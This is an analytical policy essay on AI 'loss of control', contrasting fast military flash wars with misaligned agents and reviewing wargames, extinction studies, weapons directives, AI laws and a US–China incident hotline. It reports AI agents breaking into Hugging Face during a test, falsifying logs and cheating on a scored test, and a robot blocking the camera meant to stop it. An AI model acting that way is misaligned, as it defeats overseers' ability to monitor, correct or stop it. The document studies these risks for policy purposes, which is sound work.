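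Two days after the April exercise, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held a separate workshop on AI in nuclear command for more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. The workshop was about deterrence and strategic stability over the next five years, according to IST's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025).

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes more fully how players dealt with an unknown culprit. From spring 2025, RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times, with different players as the president's senior national security advisers. The researchers counted 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts.

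In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives had carried out the attack and were now spreading through computer systems everywhere and taking over factories.

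During the first turn, players in all four runs discussed who was most likely responsible, and their response depended on the answer. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need to cooperate with China even faster, to lock down networks before the agents spread.

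The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. If they had wrongly blamed China, they would have mobilised against a government whose help they urgently needed. China might then have mobilised too, adding a military crisis to the loss of control over a misaligned AI. Uncertainty about further attacks made this mistake more tempting by pushing players towards more aggressive action.

RAND's heading for this issue, "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC Involvement?", suggests that the People's Republic of China (PRC) was a leading suspect, but it doesn't show how many players suspected China first. The exercise's series title, "Day After AGI", also made a rogue AI easier to suspect than it would be in real life. Officials facing a real cyberattack would not have that hint and might take longer to consider a rogue AI.

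They might also have trouble getting reliable evidence about the AI. RAND's players thought the government would need AI companies to help analyse the agents, and the owners of affected networks to provide information. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes later exercises in which the government had no trustworthy way to assess a model's risks independently, so it had to rely on voluntary and possibly biased assessments from the developer. A company whose system had escaped might be slow to say so, and a foreign government would probably deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty.

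The players in the Robot Insurgency exercises therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame. They proposed strengthening cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These steps could limit the damage while investigators worked, but the players would still have to decide whether to prepare for war with China or ask for its help.

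## What sceptical security writers rejected

A security writer who dismisses talk of AI "out of control" may be rejecting the idea that AI could fire missiles without permission, that it could have goals of its own, or that it could kill everyone. A writer can reject any one of these ideas and accept the other two, so dismissals need to be read as closely as endorsements.

### A person in the loop

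Pentagon officials often answered fears about AI by referring to Skynet, the military computer network in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, told the New York Times that there was "so much fear out there about killer robots and Skynet", but that in life-and-death decisions "there will always be a man in the loop" (reproduced in Perlongo 2016, *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*). Officials were still giving this assurance in 2018, according to Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*.

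The argument is that Skynet can do harm because it uses force without a person's approval, and that no American machine can do what Skynet did because American forces will always need that approval before they kill.

The promise, if it holds, rules out a machine that kills on its own authority. But Work made an exception. He told an audience in 2016 that the Pentagon would delegate authority to machines only "in things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare", the Daily Herald reported. In a later interview with the Center for Public Integrity, he said that no human could keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines".

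The exception covers some of the cases where a flash war is most plausible, as well as the most obvious route for a misaligned agent. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into computer networks without needing lethal authority.

The rule also required less human control than "in the loop" suggests. Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017) describes a conference that year where Work said that people might launch a weapon with a prioritised list of five permitted targets. If it couldn't find the fifth, it would dive into the ocean or destroy itself. A person would choose the targets but wouldn't approve each strike. The list limits what one weapon can do, but it doesn't ensure that the targets are right or that the enemy's systems will respond as expected.

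Richard Danzig objected to relying on the human at all. Officers see most of a modern battle on screens, after computers have combined and interpreted the sensor data, so the person making the decision isn't an independent check on the machine. In an example from Breaking Defense, software blames Russia for a North Korean cyberattack on the American power grid. A human would still decide whether to retaliate, but against the wrong country. A RAND nuclear specialist quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018) similarly argued that leaders who fear they will lose if they hesitate may act sooner, so AI could make war more likely while humans are "still quote-unquote in control".

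Neither objection depends on a machine having its own goals. Danzig thought simple error was far more likely than a hostile military AI. But his point about evidence applies at least as strongly to a misaligned AI adviser, which could choose what to show the officer. The Pentagon's assurance settled who would authorise a strike, which is only a small part of either kind of loss of control.

### The case against delegated launch

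The defence writer Peter W. Singer argued in AI Frontiers in June 2026 that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear launch, now or in the future. He gave technical, legal, political and military reasons.

The technical reason is that an AI system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to withstand an enemy feeding it misleading data, which has proved very difficult. There are also no data on how to fight a nuclear war. The legal reason is that American law calls for a human in the loop, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch nuclear weapons.

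Singer concedes that technology and laws can change, so he relies most on a political argument. He thinks leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand over the decision. An elected leader who proposed doing so would face a public outcry, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power.

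Finally, armed forces have little need for such a system. They want AI to speed up the repeated work of finding moving targets, striking them and checking the results. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance, so this speed adds little.

The political reason is strong for a government that expects to survive an attack, but weaker for one that doesn't. Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger for Perimeter, and American presidents delegated some nuclear authority to commanders. Singer writes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed easily because neither would ever have considered handing over the decision. That may be true of them, but it is weaker evidence about a smaller nuclear state that fears losing its leaders in the first hour.

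Even if Singer is right about every government, he considers two cases, in which a leader either asks AI for advice on a nuclear strike or has already handed it the decision. AI can also affect what leaders believe before they ask anything. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that image-recognition and language models outside nuclear command can amplify the effects of other information that shapes nuclear decisions. Even with a ban on automatic launch, a misaligned system might distort such information. It could also do great harm without involving nuclear weapons, for example by disabling power grids or spreading through rented servers.

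Singer's title claims only that AI won't start a nuclear war, so his argument isn't missing anything it needs. But he describes the fear of AI and nuclear weapons as "an essential element" in research on existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. This is misleading, because people could lose control of a misaligned system in a world without nuclear weapons. A reader might conclude that Singer has refuted the main worry of AI safety researchers, although he never says so.

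He accepts that AI is making nuclear war more likely through human decisions, and names three mechanisms.

Countries used to tolerate being behind in arms races. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 large warships and Britain 29, yet the German navy fought the British to a draw in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States has about 3,700. Singer thinks leaders would not accept a similar gap in AI, partly because they fear that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead.

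AI may lead governments to miscalculate. Fake images have already misled heads of state, and AI trained on one war may be wrong about the next. Leaders may also assume that AI favours whoever attacks first, as they wrongly assumed about railways and artillery before 1914. Rivals hide their best systems, so those systems may first be used against each other in battle.

AI helps hypersonic glide weapons manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later. Leaders who once had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond might have fewer than ten.

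All three can contribute to operational loss of control, and none requires an unintended goal. The omission is most noticeable in the discussion of arms racing. Singer imagines an AI that becomes "infinitely better than its competition, forever", but considers only the advantage to the country that owns it and its rivals' fear, not whether the owner could still control it. His remedies, which include limits on hypersonic weapons and better education for leaders, also address human decisions about war.

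Other security writers choose similar questions. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes debate over whether the race to build human-level AI is more dangerous than the uncertain period before it, and whether such AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's most important nuclear effect will be on how people think about escalation and bargaining. These are reasonable subjects for specialists in conflict, and choosing them does not mean rejecting concerns about misaligned AI.

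### Could AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which tested a much stronger claim. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill every human being, rather than only cause civilisation to collapse.

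Vermeer's team considered an AI that could launch every nuclear warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in all. They concluded that the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and widely spread, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

The RAND team found pathogens harder to dismiss as a route to human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. It thought a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to be almost 100 per cent lethal, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The report said the team could not rule this out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

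The report also rejected ordinary climate change as an extinction threat, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries or longer. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report called these gases a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what part AI would play.

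So the team did not show that extinction was impossible. They concluded that it would be extremely hard to bring about, that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, and that an AI would need four things:

- an objective of causing human extinction,
- control of the physical systems that would do the killing,
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions,
- the ability to keep going after the people who maintained it were dead.

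Vermeer says his team asked only whether AI could succeed if it tried, so the study doesn't estimate how likely AI is to acquire a dangerous goal. He thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, and he supports spending on AI safety research.

An AI could be out of control without coming close to causing human extinction. If it had the second and third items on the list but couldn't maintain its own computers, its operators might still lose control of a power network for months. RAND's nuclear result also covers both senses of loss of control without distinguishing between them. RAND considered governments that deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions, AI that deceives leaders, and AI that takes control without permission. The first could produce an operational failure even if the AI had no unintended goal, while the third fits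 a misaligned system better. Humanity would survive in either case, because the result depends on the number and effects of the warheads.

The Sociable lost this distinction by treating the three routes as conditions that must all be met. In its version, people would have to give AI the decision, and the AI would have to deceive them and have access to the launch systems. That makes nuclear use seem much less likely than in RAND's account, where any one of the routes might be enough.

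In its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that a more intelligent system need not choose any of RAND's three methods, and that taking control requires far less killing than extinction does. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. The Observatory argued that an AI that had taken control could kill the rest of humanity later, by any method and at any speed.

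This exposes a gap in Vermeer's argument, which has the AI hide what it is doing because he assumes that people can still stop it. If they had already lost control, concealment would matter much less. But the Dutch example doesn't show that an AI could take control so easily. Germany had an army in the Netherlands that could enforce the surrender, and the Allies liberated the country five years later. An AI would need its own way to enforce obedience and keep people from regaining control. A commenter on the reply also defended RAND's narrow scope, on the grounds that the team had set out to study ways of killing everyone and never claimed that anything less would be acceptable.

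Vermeer also co-wrote the report by Smith and colleagues on the Robot Insurgency exercises, in which players faced uncontrolled AI agents, so he had not simply overlooked loss of control. His extinction study is best read as a rejection of the idea that killing everyone would be easy.

### The machine that seizes the missiles

Singer traces the pairing of AI and nuclear weapons in film back to *The Invisible Boy* in 1957. Later films show different kinds of machine. Vox's *How AI might actually start a nuclear war* (2025) contrasts Skynet, which becomes sentient and fires missiles at America, with WOPR, the computer in *WarGames* (1983), which nearly starts a war through a miscommunication. The Soviet doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* has no aims. Its builders made it automatic and impossible to switch off, like Schelling's black box, but had not yet told anyone about it.

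These differences are easy to overlook. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* describes *The Terminator*, *WarGames* and *Dr. Strangelove* as films in which computers take launch decisions away from their designers, although the designers in *Dr. Strangelove* deliberately gave up that decision.

Skynet combines a military system that can fire missiles with a goal its makers never intended, so a critic can reject the film's plot by ruling out either part. A general can promise that a person will keep control of the missiles, but even if that is true, it does not address the risk of a misaligned agent with internet access. An engineer may be right that computers do not spontaneously come to hate people, but two air defences could still fire at each other as programmed.

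The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon is worrying about 'Terminator' coming true. Seriously* conflated the two meanings in 2016. It reported that a top American officer did not find Skynet too far-fetched, and the article described Skynet as a network that becomes self-aware and sees humans as the enemy. It then said that "that kind of autonomy" was not far off. But its estimate of "a decade or so away" was for weapons that people could program to kill without human input, and such weapons would not need to be self-aware to attack the enemy their owners chose.

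The image also shapes official replies. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that WOPR, the computer in the film *WarGames*, was the machine "everyone is scared about" and that his headquarters would never have one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) explains that some people had taken his earlier remarks to mean that he wanted AI to decide on nuclear use. He wanted AI to help him give the president options in minutes instead of hours, with a person still making the decision. His answer addresses the fear of a machine like WOPR, but a poor list of options could still mislead the president.

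At another event, described in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, a panellist named Neuman said nuclear forces must have a human in the loop because AI is "only as good as the data that is fed into it". This is a sensible warning about malfunctions, but a misaligned AI adviser could mislead its users even with perfect data.

Films can also increase concern. Fortune (2023) reports that President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine, before issuing his order on AI that year. Bruce Reed, the aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not already been worried, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The story shows that these images reach the highest level of government, though it is unclear from it which danger Biden had in mind.

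### Sceptics who saw the difference

Some security writers and officials knew about both dangers and judged one more urgent. Work told the 2017 conference that nobody had yet seen enough narrow AI systems working together to know how they would interact. He discussed artificial general intelligence separately, as something that might one day let a weapon choose its own targets, and said the United States did not want to pursue this "at this time".

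Two years later, in Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots 'Unethical' & 'Immoral'* (2019), Work dismissed fears of a weapon that operates unsupervised and picks its own targets, because no such weapon existed. He was much more alarmed by two operational dangers: an AI in nuclear command that would "launch on certain parameters", and one in a Chinese command centre that advised a pre-emptive strike.

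The venture capitalist Jacob Vogelstein said at the 2017 conference that a failure in an automated launch system was much more likely to "kill us all" than an intelligent system plotting to take over the world. This ranking was reasonable because ordinary software faults happen constantly, and one fault in a system already connected to weapons might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A runaway AI would need an unintended goal, access to resources, and the ability to evade everyone who tried to stop it. No AI system in 2017 came close to having those abilities.

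But his two options, a plotting machine or a coding mistake, did not cover an example from the same conference. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University described a prototype warehouse robot that put boxes down a chute. A camera monitored the robot so that it could be turned off at the right time, and the robot learned to block the camera and put all the boxes down the chute. It had an unintended goal and interfered with the means of stopping it, though it was not trying to take over the world and its motors and sensors evidently worked.

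The capability part of Vogelstein's argument is also weaker now. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before humanity could lose control. It adds that some agents have recently behaved in ways that resemble what people fear. It is still reasonable to think that a permanent loss of control is unlikely, but no longer to say that misaligned agents exist only in films.

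Leah Siskind, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, makes a different complaint in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026). She argues that AI companies use such language to avoid responsibility. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, somebody had relaxed the safety limits for the test, designed the isolated environment and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. She calls all these decisions "reviewable and preventable".

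Siskind's argument about blame is strong, and it helps identify what to inspect next time. But it doesn't show that the agents had the goal their testers intended, and she herself writes that they "went rogue and cheated". A company can be fully responsible for losing control of a system. Her argument would reassure us about future systems only if the people reviewing these decisions could foresee which ones a misaligned agent would exploit.

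These doubts about machine goals don't make a flash war less likely. The best reasons to doubt that one will happen include the slowness of most weapons and the possibility, raised in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that new risks will make decision-makers more cautious. These factors would do little to limit a misaligned agent inside a private company.

### When safety writers set war aside

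AI safety writers could make the opposite mistake and dismiss military accidents because these would probably not end human history, though clear examples are hard to find. The Existential Risk Observatory calls loss of control "the most important existential AI threat model", but it also wants governments to urgently manage the nuclear risks in RAND's study, "whether existential or not". In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre asks how anyone could end a war fought at superhuman speed. The interview appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers care about existential risk.

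The closest case is *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a book chapter that concludes lethal autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves, given their cost and the number states are likely to build. But it still treats AI-related war as a potential global catastrophe, and rates the danger as significantly higher where military AI intersects with nuclear weapons.

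A writer might also give priority to extinction without misunderstanding anything. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of an accidental war that kills 50 million people, and a 0.01 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion. The expected number of deaths is 1 million from the war and 800,000 from AI. Someone who counts only people alive today would worry slightly more about the war, while someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent would worry far more about AI. They disagree about what matters, so a better definition of "loss of control" wouldn't settle their disagreement.

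The two outcomes may be harder to separate than this example suggests. According to The Sociable, RAND warned in its extinction report that a population reduced by one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes Atoosa Kasirzadeh's argument that smaller AI-related harms could gradually weaken society until a critical event causes an irreversible collapse. She sees no inherent reason to think this less likely than a single decisive catastrophe. If she is right, a flash war that killed a million people could increase the risk of extinction even though nearly everyone survived it.

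## Which official commitments address which loss of control

Governments have adopted or proposed rules on both dangers, but few use the words "loss of control", and the phrase can mean quite different things in those that do. What a text could prevent depends on what it requires or forbids and whom it binds.

### Rules for weapons

The United States regulates its autonomous weapons mainly through Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not that a person approve each attack. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

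The directive's 2012 edition called for systems robust enough to avoid "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning that an enemy or a hacker takes over the weapon. This is neither of the two senses of "loss of control" compared in this report. The 2023 edition drops the phrase and refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

Most of the directive is about failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Such failures can have causes such as human error, faulty software, jamming, enemy decoys or an unexpected situation on the battlefield. These causes cover much of what went wrong with the Patriots in 2003.

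The directive is less suited to the two air defences that fired at each other across the strait. Each battery attacked what its commanders had set it to attack, so its designers could have followed the directive in good faith. The directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", but American testers can't run the other side's software. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but supervised weapons that protect staffed bases or ships from sudden or massed attacks are exempt. The exemption is understandable, because a ship's crew may have no other way to survive a salvo of missiles. However, the exempt weapons are among those most likely to take part in a very fast exchange.

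The directive would partly cover a weapon with an unintended goal. One of the ethical principles it incorporates calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", whatever the cause of that behaviour. This would help if somebody noticed the behaviour and the off switch still worked. But the directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. It wouldn't have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, even if the Pentagon had been running them, and it probably wouldn't cover a warning system that misled its commander. It also doesn't bind the CIA, according to the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

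The policy may soon change. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst noted that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year, and asked whether the rules were keeping pace. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, answered that the framework "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that could hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. An update might tighten or loosen the rules, but that example concerns speed rather than AI systems with unintended goals.

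Other countries have accepted similar ideas in the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states undertake to reduce the risk of automation bias, an operational danger, by training the people who use military AI. They should also be able to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour, which could help with either danger as long as a system can still be switched off.

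The February 2023 version of the declaration also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The version that states endorsed that November left this out. The word "informing" would have extended the commitment to warning and advice.

### Human control over nuclear use

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement with no means of verifying compliance. Read literally, it rules out an automatic trigger like the one Surikov's team designed for Perimeter. But it covers only the decision itself, so a president could honour it and still order a launch because of a false alarm, or because a misaligned system had given him a distorted account of events.

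Later descriptions have exaggerated the statement's scope. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), both sides agreed "to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons". That would have been a much broader promise, also covering warning, communications and planning.

The same article describes talks in Switzerland earlier in 2024. Four people who attended said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Months later the two presidents agreed on nuclear use. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called this "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. That is a reasonable claim about diplomacy, but neither country had to give anything up, and they still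 disagreed about runaway AI.

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems, not just of the final decision, so it could apply to an AI system that gives misleading advice as well as to a faulty sensor. But it is only a recommendation, and several nuclear-armed states opposed it.

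The United States moved closer to a binding rule in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Nearly all the security experts in IST's survey wanted people to make that decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the draft does not include one. AI could therefore still help to pick targets and rank the options a president sees.

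The draft's rules for other weapons are more detailed. They would require operators to be able to supervise and stop a system, and would require records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository might be the most useful provision for telling the two dangers apart. A near miss with a rival's forces could show how the two sides' machines interact, and a series of odd actions that no fault explains could be an early sign of a wrong goal. However, the Pentagon office that would check whether the systems work against realistic opponents faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

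None of this is law yet. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212. By mid-November the Senate had not taken up its bill, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass a final version by 3 January 2027, both bills expire, and a new Congress with Democratic majorities will have to start again. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the prospects hadn't improved much by early December.

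### Rules for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The larger ones must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These include the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. Companies must also consider models they use only internally. This matters in cases like GPT-6.1 Astra, whose problems were found before release.

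SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include cases where loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury, though the law doesn't define loss of control. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

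These rules were written with runaway AI in mind, but it isn't obvious how they would apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, one of the clearest incidents so far. There were no reported injuries, so the loss-of-control item probably wouldn't apply. But the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That might count as deceiving the developer, depending on whose monitoring they were trying to defeat. It happened during a test, but OpenAI might not be able to rely on the exception because the test measured the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, not their honesty. Lawyers could also argue about whether the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

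SB 53 would do little about a flash war because it regulates AI developers rather than armies, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess loss of control as one of four specified risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code uses "loss of control" in the AI safety sense, listing misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible sources. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover an air-defence battery.

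The broadest definition of loss of control is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes AI systems breaking rules set by their operators, working beyond their intended scope, or subverting oversight or shutdown. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for advanced AI systems, and companies could not deploy them without taking part. Like the defence bills, it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

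A regulator might want to hear about all these cases, since a small breach can be a warning of something worse. But if testers found 99 systems that edited a file they should have left alone and one that disabled its off switch, a report of "100 loss-of-control scenarios" would be accurate under the bill but would give legislators almost no idea how often AI systems resist shutdown. The definition, though broad, fits the exchange across the strait poorly, because each battery followed its operators' rules. The bill's clause on unpredictable behaviour that harms humanity might cover the exchange, but its drafters were evidently thinking about a single system and the people responsible for it.

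### One hotline, two emergencies

Rival governments often reduce the danger of war through confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notice of missile tests and rules for encounters at sea. These measures leave each side's weapons in place but make the two sides less likely to misread each other. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a measure of this kind for AI.

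*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. In the American version, the two countries agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese version uses "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American wording isn't limited to machines that far surpass people. The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due by November.

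Neither announcement defines an incident. The White House text doesn't identify the agencies that will run the channel or the types of incident it would be used for, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) pointed out. The channel also has no starting date, and it is unclear what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

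Arab48 reports that, before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In VOA's article, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought that any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The channel therefore seems to be meant largely for AI systems that escape human control, although hotlines were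 invented to deal with misunderstandings between governments.

In the exchange across the strait, the ninety seconds of automatic fire would be over too quickly for a telephone call to interrupt. The hotline would become useful a few minutes later, when one government could explain that its batteries had fired without an order and both could tell their forces to stop while they investigated. This might well prevent a war, because each side would have regained control of its own weapons and would mainly need to know what the other intended.

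Suppose that the runaway agent from the first example has copied itself to servers in both countries. A call could stop one government from blaming the other, a mistake that might have brought the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise close to war with China. The governments could also use it to share technical details, such as how to recognise the agent's traffic and which computers to disconnect. But neither government could order the agent to stop, even after the call.

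To estimate roughly what the call might achieve, suppose there are 100 copies of the agent, 60 on American servers and 40 on Chinese ones. Without Chinese help, the 40 survive whatever the Americans do. With it, if investigators have a 95 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, the chance that they find all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per copy, it is about 90 per cent. A single surviving copy might spread again, so cooperation is necessary in this example, but it is enough only if both countries are already extremely good at finding the agent.

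A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. Triolo argued that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The normal 15-day deadline under SB 53 would be far too long if an agent were still spreading.

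Even a prompt report might not be believed, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to claim that an agent had escaped. The other side would want evidence, which might reveal how advanced a company's models were or where its security was weak. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but he thought its survival would depend on how the two countries protected sensitive information.

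By mid-November the two governments had made some formal progress. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said the United States had established the dialogue and that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel was still under development and would cover serious incidents involving each country's models.

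Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Better testing could do more than the hotline to address misaligned AI, because it might catch a dangerous system before an emergency call was needed. It would help less against a flash war unless the tests included military systems, and neither country is likely to show its rival how those work.

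### Is broad wording a strength?

Diplomats have good reasons to leave "AI incident" undefined. Chinese officials had no interest in discussing runaway AI in 2024, yet two years later their government accepted a channel that could cover it. An undefined term lets the two sides agree on the same wording, even though one may be thinking mainly of hackers and the other of escaped agents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. If he is right, demanding precise definitions could have left the two countries without a channel.

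Broad wording can also cover events that nobody foresaw. The American directive's phrase "unintended behavior" covers a weapon with the wrong goal, even if the drafters were thinking only of software faults. If the United States and China had agreed on a list of specific incidents in 2024, they might easily have left out hundreds of agents breaking into a company to find out how a test is scored.

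The objection is that people may count a signed pledge as progress on a danger it doesn't address. A minister asked about loss of control can truthfully answer that the great powers have agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Listeners worried about runaway AI may then think governments have begun to deal with it. The Los Angeles Times' description of the Biden–Xi statement shows how easily reports can make a narrow promise sound broader, even within the nuclear field.

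It is harder to show that this false comfort has delayed anything. Little came of the 2024 statement for more than a year, but Sullivan attributed this to the incoming Trump administration's "laissez-faire" attitude, not to a belief that the problem was solved. The administration became interested in an emergency channel in May 2026 because both governments were alarmed by Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model. The 2024 statement doesn't seem to have hindered this, and Sullivan would say that it helped.

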